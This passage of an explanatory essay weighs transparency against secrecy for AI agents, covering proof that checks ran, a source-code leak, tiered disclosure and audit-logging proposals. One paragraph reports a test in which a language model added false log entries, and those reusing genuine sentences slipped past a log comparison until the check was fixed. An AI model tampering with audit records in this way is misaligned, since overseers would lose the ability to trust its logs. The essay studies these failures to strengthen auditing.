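The system detected every simulated attempt to change the check, the answer or the signed statement. It slowed responses by about 25% to 38% and required a much more expensive computer. Users also have to trust the cloud company.

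The refund agent's provider could use such a system to prove that the $100 rule ran, without revealing its prompt. The proof would not show that the rule is good. One of the safety checks that Jin and colleagues used caught only 54% of unsafe content, and they warn that proof that a check ran should not be advertised as proof of safety.

### Three objections to disclosure

Much of what outsiders need to know about an agent would not help a competitor copy it. A rival can't build a refund agent from the knowledge that a clerk decides large refunds or that contractors can read the chats. But copying a well-tested harness could save a competitor months of work. Jin and colleagues call it unrealistic to make developers run their agents openly, because system prompts and other parts are proprietary.

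Seven of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index have an open harness or framework, so their makers evidently considered openness compatible with their business. Secrecy also does not guarantee better performance. Liu and Han found no detectable difference, on average, between the performance of the open-source OpenCode and the closed Claude Code. However, this evidence comes mostly from coding tools and platforms, and a finished refund agent may depend more on rules that its provider wants to keep private.

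On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed source code for its closed Claude Code harness by including a file in a routine update that led to about 512,000 lines of code. The company confirmed the release, blamed human error, and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed. Developers copied the code within hours. By the next day, Anthropic had used copyright requests to remove more than 8,000 copies and adaptations from the code-sharing site GitHub, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *Claude Leak Leaves Anthropic Fighting to Protect Its Edge*. The requests affected more projects than the company had intended, and it scaled them back.

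Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) concluded that the leak would not ruin Anthropic but taught competitors about its engineering for free and showed them its plans. The leak is a reason to protect complete source code and unreleased features, but it is weak evidence against publishing a description of how the current product handles approvals and failures.

**Published rules help attackers and cheats.** A security researcher quoted in The Star's *Anthropic rushes to limit leak of Claude Code source code* (2026) said the leak gave adversaries a "blueprint for what the code does under the hood". She said they could have worked this out by studying the product, but the leak made it much easier and might help them find ways around the product's protections.

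Publishing an agent's code also lets defenders find flaws. Nian and colleagues report that an automatic scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical. Attackers can run the same scan, so publishing the code makes a product safer only if someone fixes the flaws.

Dai and colleagues tested this by giving a language model the rules of their log comparison and asking it to add false entries that the comparison would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but 35 that reused a genuine sentence succeeded. The researchers changed one line to catch these and told the model about the change. All 50 of its attempts in the next round failed, though the repaired version also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records in one format.

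How much secrecy a rule needs depends on how it works. A $200 monthly cap on each customer's automatic refunds still limits losses when everyone knows about it. A fraud check that looks for certain phrases loses most of its value once cheats learn the phrases. The provider can tell the public that it checks for fraud and show the phrases to an auditor in private.

The objection that long documents go unread is largely correct about users. Most of those surveyed by Smith and colleagues had never heard of system cards. But a few expert readers can protect many others. For example, researchers and developers soon protested against the hidden restriction that Anthropic had mentioned in its system card for Fable 5.

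Builders describe a similar division. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026), 13 early adopters at a large technology company discussed multi-agent systems they had built. Some wanted detailed traces to find faults, but thought users would benefit more from a short account of what a system is for and how well it works. One said that companies list what a product can do and very rarely what it can't. Another described a catch-22 in which buyers first want proof that a system works, and may demand transparency only once they rely on it. By then, the provider may not have kept the records they ask for. All 13 worked for the same company, and their view of what users want is second-hand because none spoke purely as an ordinary user.

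### Tiers of access

The objections have more force against publishing everything than against giving each group what it can use.

| Group | What it receives | For the refund agent | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Short facts | Software proposes refunds, a clerk decides large ones, and contractors may read messages | Exact limits and fraud signals stay private |
| Business customers | Fuller records | The $100 limit, hand-off rates by task type, notices of changes, and logs of the retailer's own cases | Contract terms |
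| Auditors and regulators | Logs and code | Prompts, harness code, complete logs and staffing records | Confidentiality, and removal of personal details that the audit does not need |

The last tier resembles the EU's AI Act, which from December 2027 will let authorities, but not the public, request technical documentation on high-risk systems. Independent auditors have a weaker position. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the largest AI developers, distinguishes "black-box" access, which only lets auditors question a model and read its answers, from access to the model's internals and from "outside-the-box" access to source code, training data and internal test results. Outsiders often get only black-box access, and the developer decides whether they get even that. A developer can therefore avoid awkward questions by refusing access or choosing its own auditor, unless a law or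 a customer's contract gives the auditor a right to the records.

Auditors with more access still need the other methods. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while users and outside researchers often see behaviour that controlled tests miss. By following up a customer's complaint about a missing refund, an auditor may find a log entry that a random sample would probably have missed.

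Several recent proposals describe the records that auditors would need. Nian and colleagues suggest an Auditability Card with six questions:

- Which actions does the system record?
- Which phases does it cover, including retries, approvals and hand-offs?
- Which rules can a program check from the record?
- How far can an auditor trace responsibility?
- What protects the record from changes?
- What happens if logs are missing?

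The card is short enough for a retailer to request before signing a contract. Zhao, who co-wrote the card, adds that buyers should ask who writes each record and whether they or their auditor can obtain it.

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, come closest to covering human fallbacks. Their minimum log includes changes in the agent's state, its actions, its decisions and escalations, and every human intervention. They illustrate the framework with an email agent but have not tested it in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has developers build the logging and deployers adapt it to their use and protect it from tampering.

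Other proposals leave out the human staff. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Meta's research laboratory, proposes that an agent show its user its inputs, reasoning, plans and past actions. An agent could meet that principle without disclosing that a contractor made the phone call, unless the record of past actions includes who carried them out.

In tests that Nian and colleagues report, software that checked each tool call and kept a signed record added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds, though members of the same group built it. Privacy is a bigger obstacle to detailed logs, because a complete record of refund conversations contains names, addresses and complaints. Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields needed for the verdict. To check the hand-off rate, those fields could be a case number, the time, and whether a person or software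 made the decision.
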